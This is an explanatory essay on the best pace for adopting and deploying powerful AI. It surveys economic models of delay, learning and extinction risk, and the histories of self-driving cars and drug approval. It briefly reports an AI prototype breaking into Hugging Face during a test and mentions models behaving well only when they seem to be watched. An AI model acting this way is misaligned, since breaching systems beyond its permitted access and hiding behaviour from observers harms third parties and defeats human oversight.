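Adoption should be gradual because $\mu$, the probability that a disaster is coming, falls a little with each year that passes without one. Acemoglu and Lensman use a 20% chance of an eventual disaster and, if one is coming, an average wait of 20 years. With these figures, the probability falls to about 13% after ten years without a disaster and 8% after twenty. Industries that would do little damage can therefore switch early, while those that could do great damage should wait until a disaster looks very unlikely.

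The path is also convex, so adoption speeds up over time. The damage society can tolerate from an industry roughly doubles each time the chance of disaster halves. When the chance is already small, even a slight fall makes the new technology acceptable in many more industries. In the paper's slower-growing example, the formula implies no adoption for about 18 years, adoption in half the economy after about 35, and full adoption a few years past 40. The abstract of the published version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), makes the weaker claim that the best path is "typically" convex.

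Their most surprising result is that a technology that improves faster may deserve slower adoption. In their second example, the new technology grows at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, and full adoption takes almost 60 years instead of about 40. One reason is that the damage from a disaster grows with the technology, so a faster-growing one can soon do much more harm. The other is that when most of the benefits lie far in the future, people lose only a small part of them by starting a little later. The result holds only if the damage is large, and only after some point in time. Before then, the first industries may switch sooner if the new technology quickly becomes much better than the old one.

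Companies left to themselves adopt a risky technology too fast, because they don't count part of the damage it does to others. They may also adopt it in dangerous industries before safer ones. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A single tax on all use of the technology would slow adoption everywhere without correcting this order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest also keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen far enough.

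The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and small changes in the assumptions would change them a lot. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling the median estimate of extinction risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. They also assume people are risk-neutral, which matters a great deal in models that weigh growth against extinction. More fundamentally, they model a single technology that is either safe or dangerous all along. Although ten years without a disaster would be good evidence that today's chatbots are safe, it would be weak evidence about a future system that runs a laboratory by itself.

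### When use reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same speed however widely people use the technology. They defend this as a simplification, since people can gradually recognise many possible misuses before the technology has spread everywhere, but they admit that early use might teach people more or increase the risk. The economist Joshua Gans thinks their conclusion depends largely on this assumption. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he calls their version "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harm shows up only when people use the technology, and sooner the more people use it.

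Suppose the earlier technology, worth +100 or −300, does its harm slowly and people can stop the harm. If the technology is harmful, a year's use does only 5% of the damage, or −15, and reveals the problem. Using it now is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 15 = 77, slightly more than the 76 from waiting for perfect information. The advantage grows if people would learn less by waiting than by using it. Trying a technology can make sense even when it looks like a bad bet. With a 30% chance of harm, a permanent decision to use it would be worth −20, but trying it would still be better than refusing it if people could stop after a year.

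This changes when people can't stop using the technology. Gans compares how much of it society should adopt at first with how much it should adopt if nobody could learn more about it. An optimist here is someone who thinks, before learning more, that the benefits outweigh the expected harm.

| How people learn | If they can stop using the technology | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Adopt faster | An optimist should adopt more slowly, a pessimist may adopt faster |
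| By studying it first | No change | An optimist should adopt more slowly, a pessimist should not change course |

The bottom right of the table is close to Acemoglu and Lensman's conclusion. A pessimist would never use an irreversible technology if using it taught them nothing. But if using it is the only way to learn about it, a limited trial may be worth the risk, because good news would allow much wider use later.

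The same reasoning applies to staged release. Suppose the makers of the risky technology use it at one-tenth scale for a year, and they learn everything about its risk while doing one-tenth of the irreversible harm. The trial is worth about 70, a little less than the 76 from learning everything in a laboratory but far more than the 20 from going ahead at full scale.

Economists had noticed this distinction decades earlier. Fisher and Hanemann point out that an oil company may not know whether there is oil off the Californian coast until it drills. But they consider this example unusual, because the main uncertainty in most environmental decisions is about the damage, which people usually study through separate research. A biologist can find out whether a forest plant has medical uses without cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann therefore treat which kind of learning applies as a question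 of fact, along with how much use it takes to learn anything.

Laboratory tests work well for some products, which is why companies test medicines before selling them. Gans thinks they are less reliable when the harm depends on how people behave. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short trial but change how people treat one another once everyone uses it. Short trials may also miss the harm from chatbots that encourage delusions, because the problem develops over long conversations with vulnerable people. For biological weapons, laboratory trials are the better method, even though they are slow and expensive, because nobody should want to learn from use whether a model can help start a pandemic.

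Gans adds that learning is useful only if people can act on it. A regulator who discovers that one kind of AI is harmful needs a safer kind to encourage instead, but by then the dominant design may be too far ahead for anyone to switch. He therefore favours funding a variety of designs early, even if most companies use only one.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

In practice, people learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting, and one kind of learning may depend on the other. For example, people might notice a side effect only after several years of wide use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning in a single model.

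In one model, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology's development and deployment at each date, and a regulator wants to steer that choice. The technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which at the start. Once the company has scaled up, it can't go back. People learn more about the technology if the company moves faster, but they risk being locked into a dangerous one. Waiting reduces that risk but delays the benefits.

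The company may know more about the technology than the regulator does, and the regulator can't tell how much more. The company's interests also differ from society's, because it keeps a large share of the gains if all goes well or bears a small share of the harm if it doesn't. The regulator doesn't know exactly how much these interests differ.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator sets a maximum scale at each date and changes later limits as evidence comes in. Below the maximum, the company can do as it likes and pays nothing. The regulator finds the maximum by working out how quickly it would itself scale up the technology, given what it knows.

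They prove two theorems about the adaptive speed limit. The first is that no other system of taxes and limits gives society a better worst-case result, across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences the model allows it. The second matters because a regulator can announce a strict policy today and have good reason to abandon it next year, and a company that expects this will act accordingly. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, then among policies with the same worst-case guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace with a better one.

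The proof of the first theorem is long, but the idea is fairly simple. If the company goes as fast as the limit allows, society gets the path the regulator would have chosen. If the company goes more slowly, it gives up gains, either because it has learned something worrying or because it wants to see what happens next. Since a disaster hurts the company less than it hurts society, any reason good enough for the company to slow down is also good enough for society. The regulator therefore has to worry only about the company going too fast.

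The result assumes that the company knows at least as much as the regulator and wants the technology to turn out well for society, even though it is too willing to gamble. The theorems therefore don't cover a company that could profit from making things worse. The result also assumes that the regulator can measure the scale of the technology and enforce the limit. The model includes only one company, so it leaves out the race that makes the labs so reluctant to slow down.

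Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that learning alone is enough to justify a limit, even if nobody uses the time to make AI safer. They show that their results still hold if researchers and legislators can make a dangerous technology safe, with the work getting harder as the technology grows. In that case, waiting also gives them time to do this work.

An adaptive limit differs from a pause of fixed length. In 2023, an open letter asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that, with hindsight, the letter was premature, since stronger models had taught people a great deal and had not caused significant harm. That is reasonable, but a good outcome doesn't show that the risk was worth taking. In the worked example, using the technology now turns out well four times out of five and is still much worse than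 waiting a year to learn the truth. Koh and Sanguanmoo also wrote in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. An adaptive limit could have let the labs continue in 2023 and tightened after the break-in. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the limit, who should decide, and how anyone would enforce it.

### Releasing early in order to learn

OpenAI calls its version of learning by doing "iterative deployment". The company releases each model, sees how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases this on the view that AI will improve step by step, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. If very powerful AI instead arrived in one sudden leap, people could prepare only by treating weaker systems with far more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI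 counts its initial decision to withhold GPT-2 for fear of misuse as an example of such caution.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, disputes this history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he replied that OpenAI was already practicing iterative deployment when it released GPT-2 gradually. So a lab can learn from use and still be quite cautious, by releasing a model in small steps and pausing between them.

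OpenAI also thinks that early releases help everyone else. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes are fairly low. The argument has some merit, since teachers, courts and software companies learned about chatbots by having to deal with them, and few would have prepared for a product that existed only in a laboratory. But frequent releases help people adapt only if they have time to adjust to one model before the next arrives. And if a lab keeps its best models to itself, the public is adapting to systems that are already out of date.

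A common argument against pausing is that it would lead to a larger jump in AI capabilities later. Chips would keep improving during the pause, companies would build more data centres, and researchers would think of better methods. When the pause ended, the labs could use all of this at once, and people would face in a few months changes that would otherwise have come over several years.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), allows a rough estimate of what a lab could gain by waiting. It models a lab whose computing power doubles every six months, and so quadruples in a year. If the lab waited a year, it could then follow its original path of development exactly, one year late, with an eighth of its computers on capability research instead of half. It could use the rest for safety or for customers. If it still put half its computers into capability research,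 it would begin at about twice the speed it would have had without the delay, because in Gan's scenario quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research.

So a pause can store up progress, but only if the labs keep getting more computers and nobody limits what they do afterwards. The problem is worst when a pause ends with no limits at all. A speed limit largely avoids this problem because it still applies after the wait is over. This is therefore a good argument against a badly planned pause, but a much weaker one against slowing down in general.

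Gan's model also separates two dangers that a delay affects differently. The first comes from operating a powerful model at all, and it adds up month by month. The second comes from moving to a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far the lab moves, not how fast. A slower lab is exposed to the first danger for longer and still faces all of the second, so the extra time helps only if safety research lowers the risks. Nobody has measured how quickly it does so. In Gan's scenario, which relies on the judgments of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, the danger from the final model has to fall by a factor of about 57 to meet a set limit. That would take at least 17 months even if the lab put all its computers into safety research, and almost three years if the research were half as productive.

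### Where learning by release fails

Iterative deployment relies on the lab being able to correct its mistakes, which it can't do with an open-weight model. If the lab learns that such a model is dangerous, it can only warn people and build the next one differently.

Small releases don't help here either. A trial at one-tenth scale was worth about 70 because it did only a tenth of the harm. If a single copy in the wrong hands could cause all the harm, the same trial would be worth about 16, less than the 20 from a full-scale release. The lab would take the entire risk and delay most of the benefit. A lab that fears this kind of harm has to learn as much as it can before the first release.

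The lessons also have to be visible. OpenAI can see that users are trying to write scam emails and adjust the next model accordingly. It would have a harder time learning from a model that behaved well whenever it seemed likely that someone was watching. As models have become better at telling a test from real use, a long record of good behaviour has become weaker evidence that they are safe. The same problem affects Acemoglu and Lensman's falling estimate of risk, which assumes that years without a disaster are evidence that the risk is low.

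Finally, some harm comes before release, as in the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's experience of releasing earlier models had not prevented. Labs can learn from internal use if they start on a small scale and supervise it closely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company gave limited internal access to a model trained to work on long tasks and saw new kinds of failure that its usual tests before deployment had missed. It paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

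This supports Gans on one point, since use revealed something that testing had not. But the use was internal, so it gives no reason to hurry a product to market. It also shows that a model can cause trouble during development, as soon as staff connect it to real tools. The better the model, the more a lab could lose by discovering its faults this way. OpenAI accepts that learning as it goes may at some point not be enough. Its *AI progress and recommendations* raises the possibility that the whole field should slow down to study AI systems more carefully as they approach recursive self-improvement.

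## What does delay cost?

If the whole field slowed down to study AI more carefully, people would wait longer for whatever good it could do. Some would die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure, and others would stay poor longer. These losses are easy to overlook, as they were when earlier medicines arrived late, because nobody can say which patients would have lived. How they compare with the risk of catastrophe depends partly on what AI can do and partly on the philosophical question of whether to count people who do not exist yet.

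### Counting everyone who might ever live

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) calculated how many potential lives are lost by delaying the settlement of other stars, whose energy goes to waste until a future civilisation uses it. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion lives that could have been worth living.

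Bostrom argues that utilitarians who want to maximise total well-being should put speed second to reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny part of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so Bostrom reckons that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

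By the same arithmetic, a lab should wait a year if that would lower the risk by more than one in a billion, which would justify almost any delay that did some good. But the argument favours safety, and delay is only one way to pursue it, so it would also rule out a delay that raised the risk by the same amount, perhaps by giving a careless rival the lead or by leaving the world exposed to other dangers for longer.

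The paper also considers a "person-affecting" view, which holds that people have obligations to those who exist or will exist, but no duty to bring more happy people into existence. On this view, extinction would be terrible mainly because it would cut about 40 years from the average living person's life. If new technology might let people live far longer, those alive today also have a strong interest in getting it before they die. Bostrom concluded that someone with this view would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

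### Counting only people alive now

More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tried to work out that balance. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. Bostrom thinks building it is more like risky surgery for a fatal heart disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless medicine improves enormously.

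The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in a given year is about 0.07%, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let $x$ be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

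$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400}\approx 97\%.$$

This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

In practice, people could also launch later, after safety research had reduced the risk. Every year of waiting then saves some people from a failed launch, but others die before they can benefit from a successful one. Bostrom's formula for the best date amounts to launching when the risk has fallen to

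$$p=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r},$$

where $m_0$ is today's yearly death rate (1/40), $m_1$ is the death rate after success (1/1400), and $r$ is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is at or below | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
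| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years |

Very slow progress favours an immediate launch because waiting achieves so little, while very fast progress favours a short wait because researchers soon finish most of the work. Intermediate rates of progress favour the longest waits.

Other assumptions change the answer by a few years. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if people care 3% less about each successive year, because the distant centuries of extra life then matter less. If life after success is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Most people would not value 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40, because extra years matter less to someone who already has many. Adjusting for this as well, using a typical figure from health economics, raises the wait to about 8.5 years.

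Making the future better has little effect on how long it is best to wait. Even if life after success were infinitely good, the best wait in this example would still be about three and a half years. People have to survive the launch to enjoy that life, so they still gain from making the launch safer.

These calculations assume that safety research proceeds at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once researchers had the finished system, since they could test it directly and use its abilities in their own work. Progress would be fastest in the first weeks or months, somewhat slower over the next year or so, and much slower after that. A short pause just before full deployment would therefore improve safety more than the same pause earlier. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then wait a few months or years before fully deploying it.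 He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

This is much closer to the case for caution than the 97% figure suggests, because Bostrom recommends delaying deployment even when millions of people die during the delay. If researchers can run informative tests, he also recommends letting the results decide the release date. But the plan relies on the lab keeping the finished system under control and safe from theft while studying it. OpenAI's prototype broke into Hugging Face during a test, so this condition is hard to meet. Labs that can't meet it need to pause before finishing the system.

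The best date also differs from person to person. An 80-year-old with a weak heart can't wait ten years, while a healthy 20-year-old can. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would generally favour speed, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as coming so early that people dismiss the next call for one, or becoming permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

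### Would people accept this bargain?

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, found Bostrom's paper alarming, especially because Bostrom had done so much to draw attention to extinction risk. He thinks the paper's narrow focus lets Bostrom argue for speed and then deny having recommended it. He also thinks the paper misrepresents what people want. He suspects most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

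That is a guess rather than a survey result, but Häggström's other main objection, that Bostrom never mentions consent, doesn't depend on it. A patient can refuse surgery, but a lab that launched superintelligence would impose the risks on everyone, including people who had said no. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. He also fears that policymakers will take the calculations literally.

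The simple rule can also justify killing most people to extend the lives of the rest. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of doom to stand for "the expected fraction of the human population that dies". Suppose someone could give 3% of people another 1,400 years each by killing the other 97%. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than the 40 years people have now, so the killing would be acceptable under the rule. Almost everyone would call this monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should prefer it to a 97% chance of extinction, because about 250 million survivors could have children and rebuild.

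Bostrom has replied that the rule shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when it would be acceptable. He also suggests that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting a risky technology advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. He says the paper examines one component of morality, the person-affecting view, which he would not endorse as the whole of it. He still thinks it is worth working out what that component implies before combining it with others. The paper concludes that its analysis does not support any particular policy.

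This is a fair defence of the paper, but it weakens the case for speed that others might draw from it, because a little concern for the future greatly changes the results. In the example above, launching after 9.4 years was best for people alive now, at a risk of 19%. If they gave up a tenth of their expected years for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk would fall to about 6%.

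### Do people who do not exist yet count?

One argument for counting only existing people is that nobody suffers by never being born. A related argument is that delay changes who is born. If AI arrives ten years later, people will meet different partners and have different children. These future people would exist under only one of the two choices, so neither choice makes any of them better or worse off. Governments also act as if living people matter most, spending far more on today's citizens than on people centuries from now.

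But most people would think it a tragedy if humanity ended, even if everyone alive had first enjoyed a long and happy life. They plan for grandchildren they don't yet have, and they expect governments to store nuclear waste safely for people they will never meet. Someone can reject Bostrom's earlier view, on which ten million years of delay could be well worth accepting, and still think that extinction is much worse than the same number of deaths spread over a century.

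The question matters beyond superintelligence. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asked whether faster science is still worthwhile if it helps people engineer deadly viruses. Clancy found that, if civilisation itself is not at risk, faster science is worthwhile unless the new dangers would kill more than about 0.15% of the population each year. The forecasts Clancy considers most credible are well below that.

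If extinction is possible, whether science should go faster depends on how much one values the future and whose forecasts one trusts. In a tournament on long-term risks, subject experts' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk about 140 times as high as the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with a strong record on short-term questions. In one version of Clancy's model, using the experts' figures, faster science is a mistake for anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present well-being. With the superforecasters' figures, it is a mistake only for someone who values the future at vastly more than that.

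### How much risk is greater wealth worth?

AI could make people richer as well as healthier. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept for these gains. In his first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance that it kills everyone. Jones says he made up the risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

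People should keep using the AI until the value of a year of life, divided by a year's consumption, exceeds the growth rate divided by the risk. In this case the threshold is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the ratio today is about 6. The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them but they would still lose everything if they died.

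How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. People should then use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and running a one-in-three risk of extinction. If $\gamma$ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the limit falls from 10 to 5, which is below today's 6, so they should not use the AI at all.

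The two values of $\gamma$ give such different results because well-being has a ceiling when $\gamma$ is 2. On Jones's figures, the average American already has six-sevenths of the well-being that unlimited consumption could provide. Nobody in that position should risk much to become richer, although a poor person might reasonably accept more risk.

Jones's second model treats extinction as a single risk that people take when they adopt AI. It gives the highest risk worth accepting:

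| How quickly extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly ($\gamma$ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster ($\gamma$ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still ($\gamma$ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When $\gamma$ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model, justifies a much larger one. Extra years don't lose their value the way extra purchases do, and they directly offset the years people might lose to extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a model where the danger builds up as the economy grows. A planner tolerates very little extinction risk when $\gamma$ is above 1 and much more when it is 1 or less.

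The economic case for taking large risks therefore depends mainly on medicine. A lab whose next model will make office work cheaper can't justify its risks by citing the value of a cancer cure unless the model will also help find one.

In Jones's model, giving future people more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings unlimited wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% (with $\gamma$ at 2). If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from about 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. But this assumes that the choice is now or never. If people could wait until AI was safer, later generations could have the longer lives without anyone accepting a 91% risk. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety research can still lower the risk.

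He also treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of extinction, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. As with Bostrom's rule, people who think the chance of extinction is worse would accept less risk than the table suggests.

### Can faster growth make people safer?

Bostrom and Jones both weigh the benefits of speed against its dangers. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that there is often no such trade-off, because faster technological progress can reduce the total risk of extinction.

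They argue that halting technological progress is dangerous because nuclear weapons and the means to engineer viruses already exist. If these create even a small risk every year, a world that never advances beyond them will eventually suffer a catastrophe. Humanity can survive in the long run only if the yearly risk falls towards zero, for example through better vaccines and more reliable ways to prevent war. Faster progress would then shorten the dangerous period, even if it made some of those years more dangerous.

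Wealth could help too, because rich societies can afford to give up some consumption for safety, while poor ones accept dangerous technologies because they badly need what those technologies produce. Risk would then rise and later fall as the economy grew, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if $\gamma$ is above 1, so that as they grow richer, the value they place on extra consumption falls quickly enough for them to spend heavily on safety.

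They illustrate this with a yearly extinction risk that is about 0.1% today, rises for about 25 more years and then falls. In this example, the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. If technology suddenly jumped ahead ten years, the world would skip ten years of risk, and the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. This improvement is small, but by Bostrom's earlier reasoning it would be worth millions of years of delay.

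Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result holds most clearly for state risk, the danger of living with a technology. Like Gan, they distinguish this from transition risk, the danger of developing a new one. For transition risk, suppose progress requires ten dangerous experiments, each with a 1% chance of ending the world. The total risk is about 10% whether people do them in one year or in ten, so speed makes no difference, though stopping would lower the risk. If rushing doubles the danger of each experiment, the total rises to about 18%.

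The revised paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and may well be high. People can become both richer and safer up to that rate, and face a trade-off between wealth and safety only above it.

The risk of losing control over AI seems to come mostly from the transition to more advanced systems. Rushing that transition probably makes each step more dangerous, because researchers have less time to study one model before they train the next.

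The argument is also about speeding up all technologies together, including those that make people safer. A lab that hurries to release its next model speeds up AI, but not necessarily the security, laws and research needed to control it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology accelerates while protective measures improve at their own pace, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero.

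They also assume that a planner chooses safety policy sensibly. In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an early draft objected that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Similarly, a company that worries about falling behind other labs may spend its new wealth on competing with them.

### What each argument needs

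| Argument | What it favours | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, counting future people | Safety over speed | Possible future lives count, humanity could last for billions of years, and waiting lowers the risk |
| Bostrom, counting people alive now | Fast development, then a short pause | Success brings very long lives to almost everyone, nothing else will do so soon, and labs can safely hold a finished system |
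| Jones | Large risks for longer lives, but only small ones for wealth | Extra consumption loses its value quickly, and AI greatly reduces deaths |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Faster progress in general | Existing technology is a large part of the danger, rushing adds little to it, and societies spend their wealth on safety |

None of these models directly measures what people lose when a lab releases its next AI model three months late. Most of the benefits in Bostrom's calculation come from superintelligence, not from a somewhat better chatbot. A lab that fears its delay will hold up medical research can use a staged release to give medical researchers the model first.

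The harm from a delay also depends on whether it postpones the benefits. If a rival will release an equally good model next month, one lab's decision to wait a year delays the benefits to patients by at most a month. A lab therefore can't argue both that its pause would be pointless because rivals would go ahead and that the same pause would result in 170,000 deaths a day.

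## What happened when other technologies were rushed or held back?

Nobody has measured most of the figures in these models, so their results depend on guesses. For earlier technologies, there is a record of what happened. It is an imperfect guide, partly because people remember disasters better than inventions that never appeared, but it includes both companies that ruined themselves by rushing and patients who died while waiting for new treatments.

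### Self-driving cars

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. According to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not identify her as a pedestrian. The employee who was supposed to take over in an emergency was watching a television show on her phone. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in automatic emergency braking. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, criticised Uber's safety culture. It also told the federal road safety regulator in a letter that companies needed safety requirements for testing such cars on public roads. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020.

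In August 2023 California allowed Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. That October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks after the crash, the state regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits and said the company had at first failed to show it the part of the video with the dragging. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road everywhere, and its chief executive resigned. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

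Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, expanded more slowly. It began as a Google project in 2009, but its cars had driven only about a million miles with nobody at the wheel when Waymo (2023) reviewed their first collisions. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that weekly rides then rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. Waymo still opens new cities in stages. Its staff ride first with a specialist behind the wheel and then without one, before members of the public can ride. In Houston, it invited people from a waiting list in February 2026 and opened to everyone that August.

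In September 2026 Waymo published safety figures for 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. It estimates that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

These are the company's own calculations, though its research has been through peer review. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' warnings that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The evidence on injuries is strong, but deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. American drivers kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles, which would mean only about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have driven.

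Waymo's caution, Alphabet's money and a technical lead may all have contributed to Waymo's success. Waymo needed the money, since few startups could work for more than a decade with hardly any revenue. But General Motors spent billions on Cruise, and Uber was also well funded. Alphabet's money allowed Waymo to go slowly, though its managers still had to choose to. Waymo's technical lead also let it expand cautiously without falling behind, as it had opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, more than a year before Cruise did so in San Francisco. Three companies are too few to separate these causes, but Cruise's collapse shows that a company can lose much more from one badly handled accident than from a few months' delay.

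### The crashes that happened while everyone waited

Human drivers continued to cause fatal crashes while the companies tested their self-driving cars. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. In 2017 the research organisation RAND tried to estimate how many more people would die if the public had to wait a long time for safer cars.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In one scenario, self-driving cars went on sale in 2020, when they were only 10% safer than the average human driver. They improved with use until they were about 90% safer in 2035, and they saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another scenario, regulators insisted on nearly perfect cars, which arrived in 2040 and saved 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios Kalra and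 Groves tried. Kalra's husband ran a self-driving company at the time, though RAND says this had no influence on the work.

The result depends heavily on the 20-year delay assumed in the model. Less than six years after opening to the public, and with a fairly small fleet, Waymo reported safety gains of about the size RAND called nearly perfect. High standards may therefore take much less than 20 years to meet. But Waymo's 270 million miles are less than a hundredth of one per cent of the distance Americans drive in a year. However safe its cars are, they have so far prevented hardly any of the country's road deaths, and human drivers will keep causing those deaths while Waymo expands slowly.

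Kalra thought the right time to release self-driving cars was probably some time after they became slightly better than people but before they were nearly perfect. If they were released too early, she thought, a backlash after a crash could "grind the industry to a halt" and lead to the most deaths of all.

### Medicines

Drug regulators have faced the same problem for longer. Around 1960, doctors in many countries gave pregnant women a sedative called thalidomide for nausea. It caused birth defects in as many as 12,000 children, according to The New York Review of Books. The United States mostly avoided this harm because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the drug without better tests.

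The United States escaped thalidomide more narrowly than it sounds. Seidman writes in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that about 20,000 Americans took the drug because the law barely controlled experimental use. Doctors received more than 2.5 million tablets and had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Ten women who took these tablets early in pregnancy had babies with deformities.

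Until 1962, a company in the United States could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected to its safety within a fixed period. Congress then tightened the law, requiring companies to wait until the FDA agreed that a drug was both safe and effective. The new law set no deadline for that decision and gave the FDA control over tests on people. One company's paperwork grew from 27 pages for a drug in 1938 to about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

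The new tests might not have caught thalidomide. The Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who argue that laboratories seldom used the strain of rodent that would have revealed the damage, and that trials of the time were too small to detect it in newborns. Starting in 1960, an American official instead delayed the drug's approval by repeatedly asking for more evidence, until reports of deformed babies arrived from Europe. Waiting let Americans learn about the danger from patients in other countries, but no country would have that advantage if all of them waited.

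In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Peltzman (1973) tried to measure what the 1962 law cost consumers. The number of drugs with a new active ingredient fell from about 41 a year in 1951–62 to about 16 a year in 1963–70. Peltzman used the growth of the drug market and of spending on doctors to predict that 41 a year would have appeared under the old law. The new law's main purpose was to stop people from wasting money on drugs that didn't work. If doctors had been prescribing many such drugs, Peltzman reasoned, demand for a new drug should have fallen as they learned from experience. It hardly fell, so Peltzman concluded that there was little waste to prevent. Overall, the estimated loss to consumers was perhaps $330–400 million a year, equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

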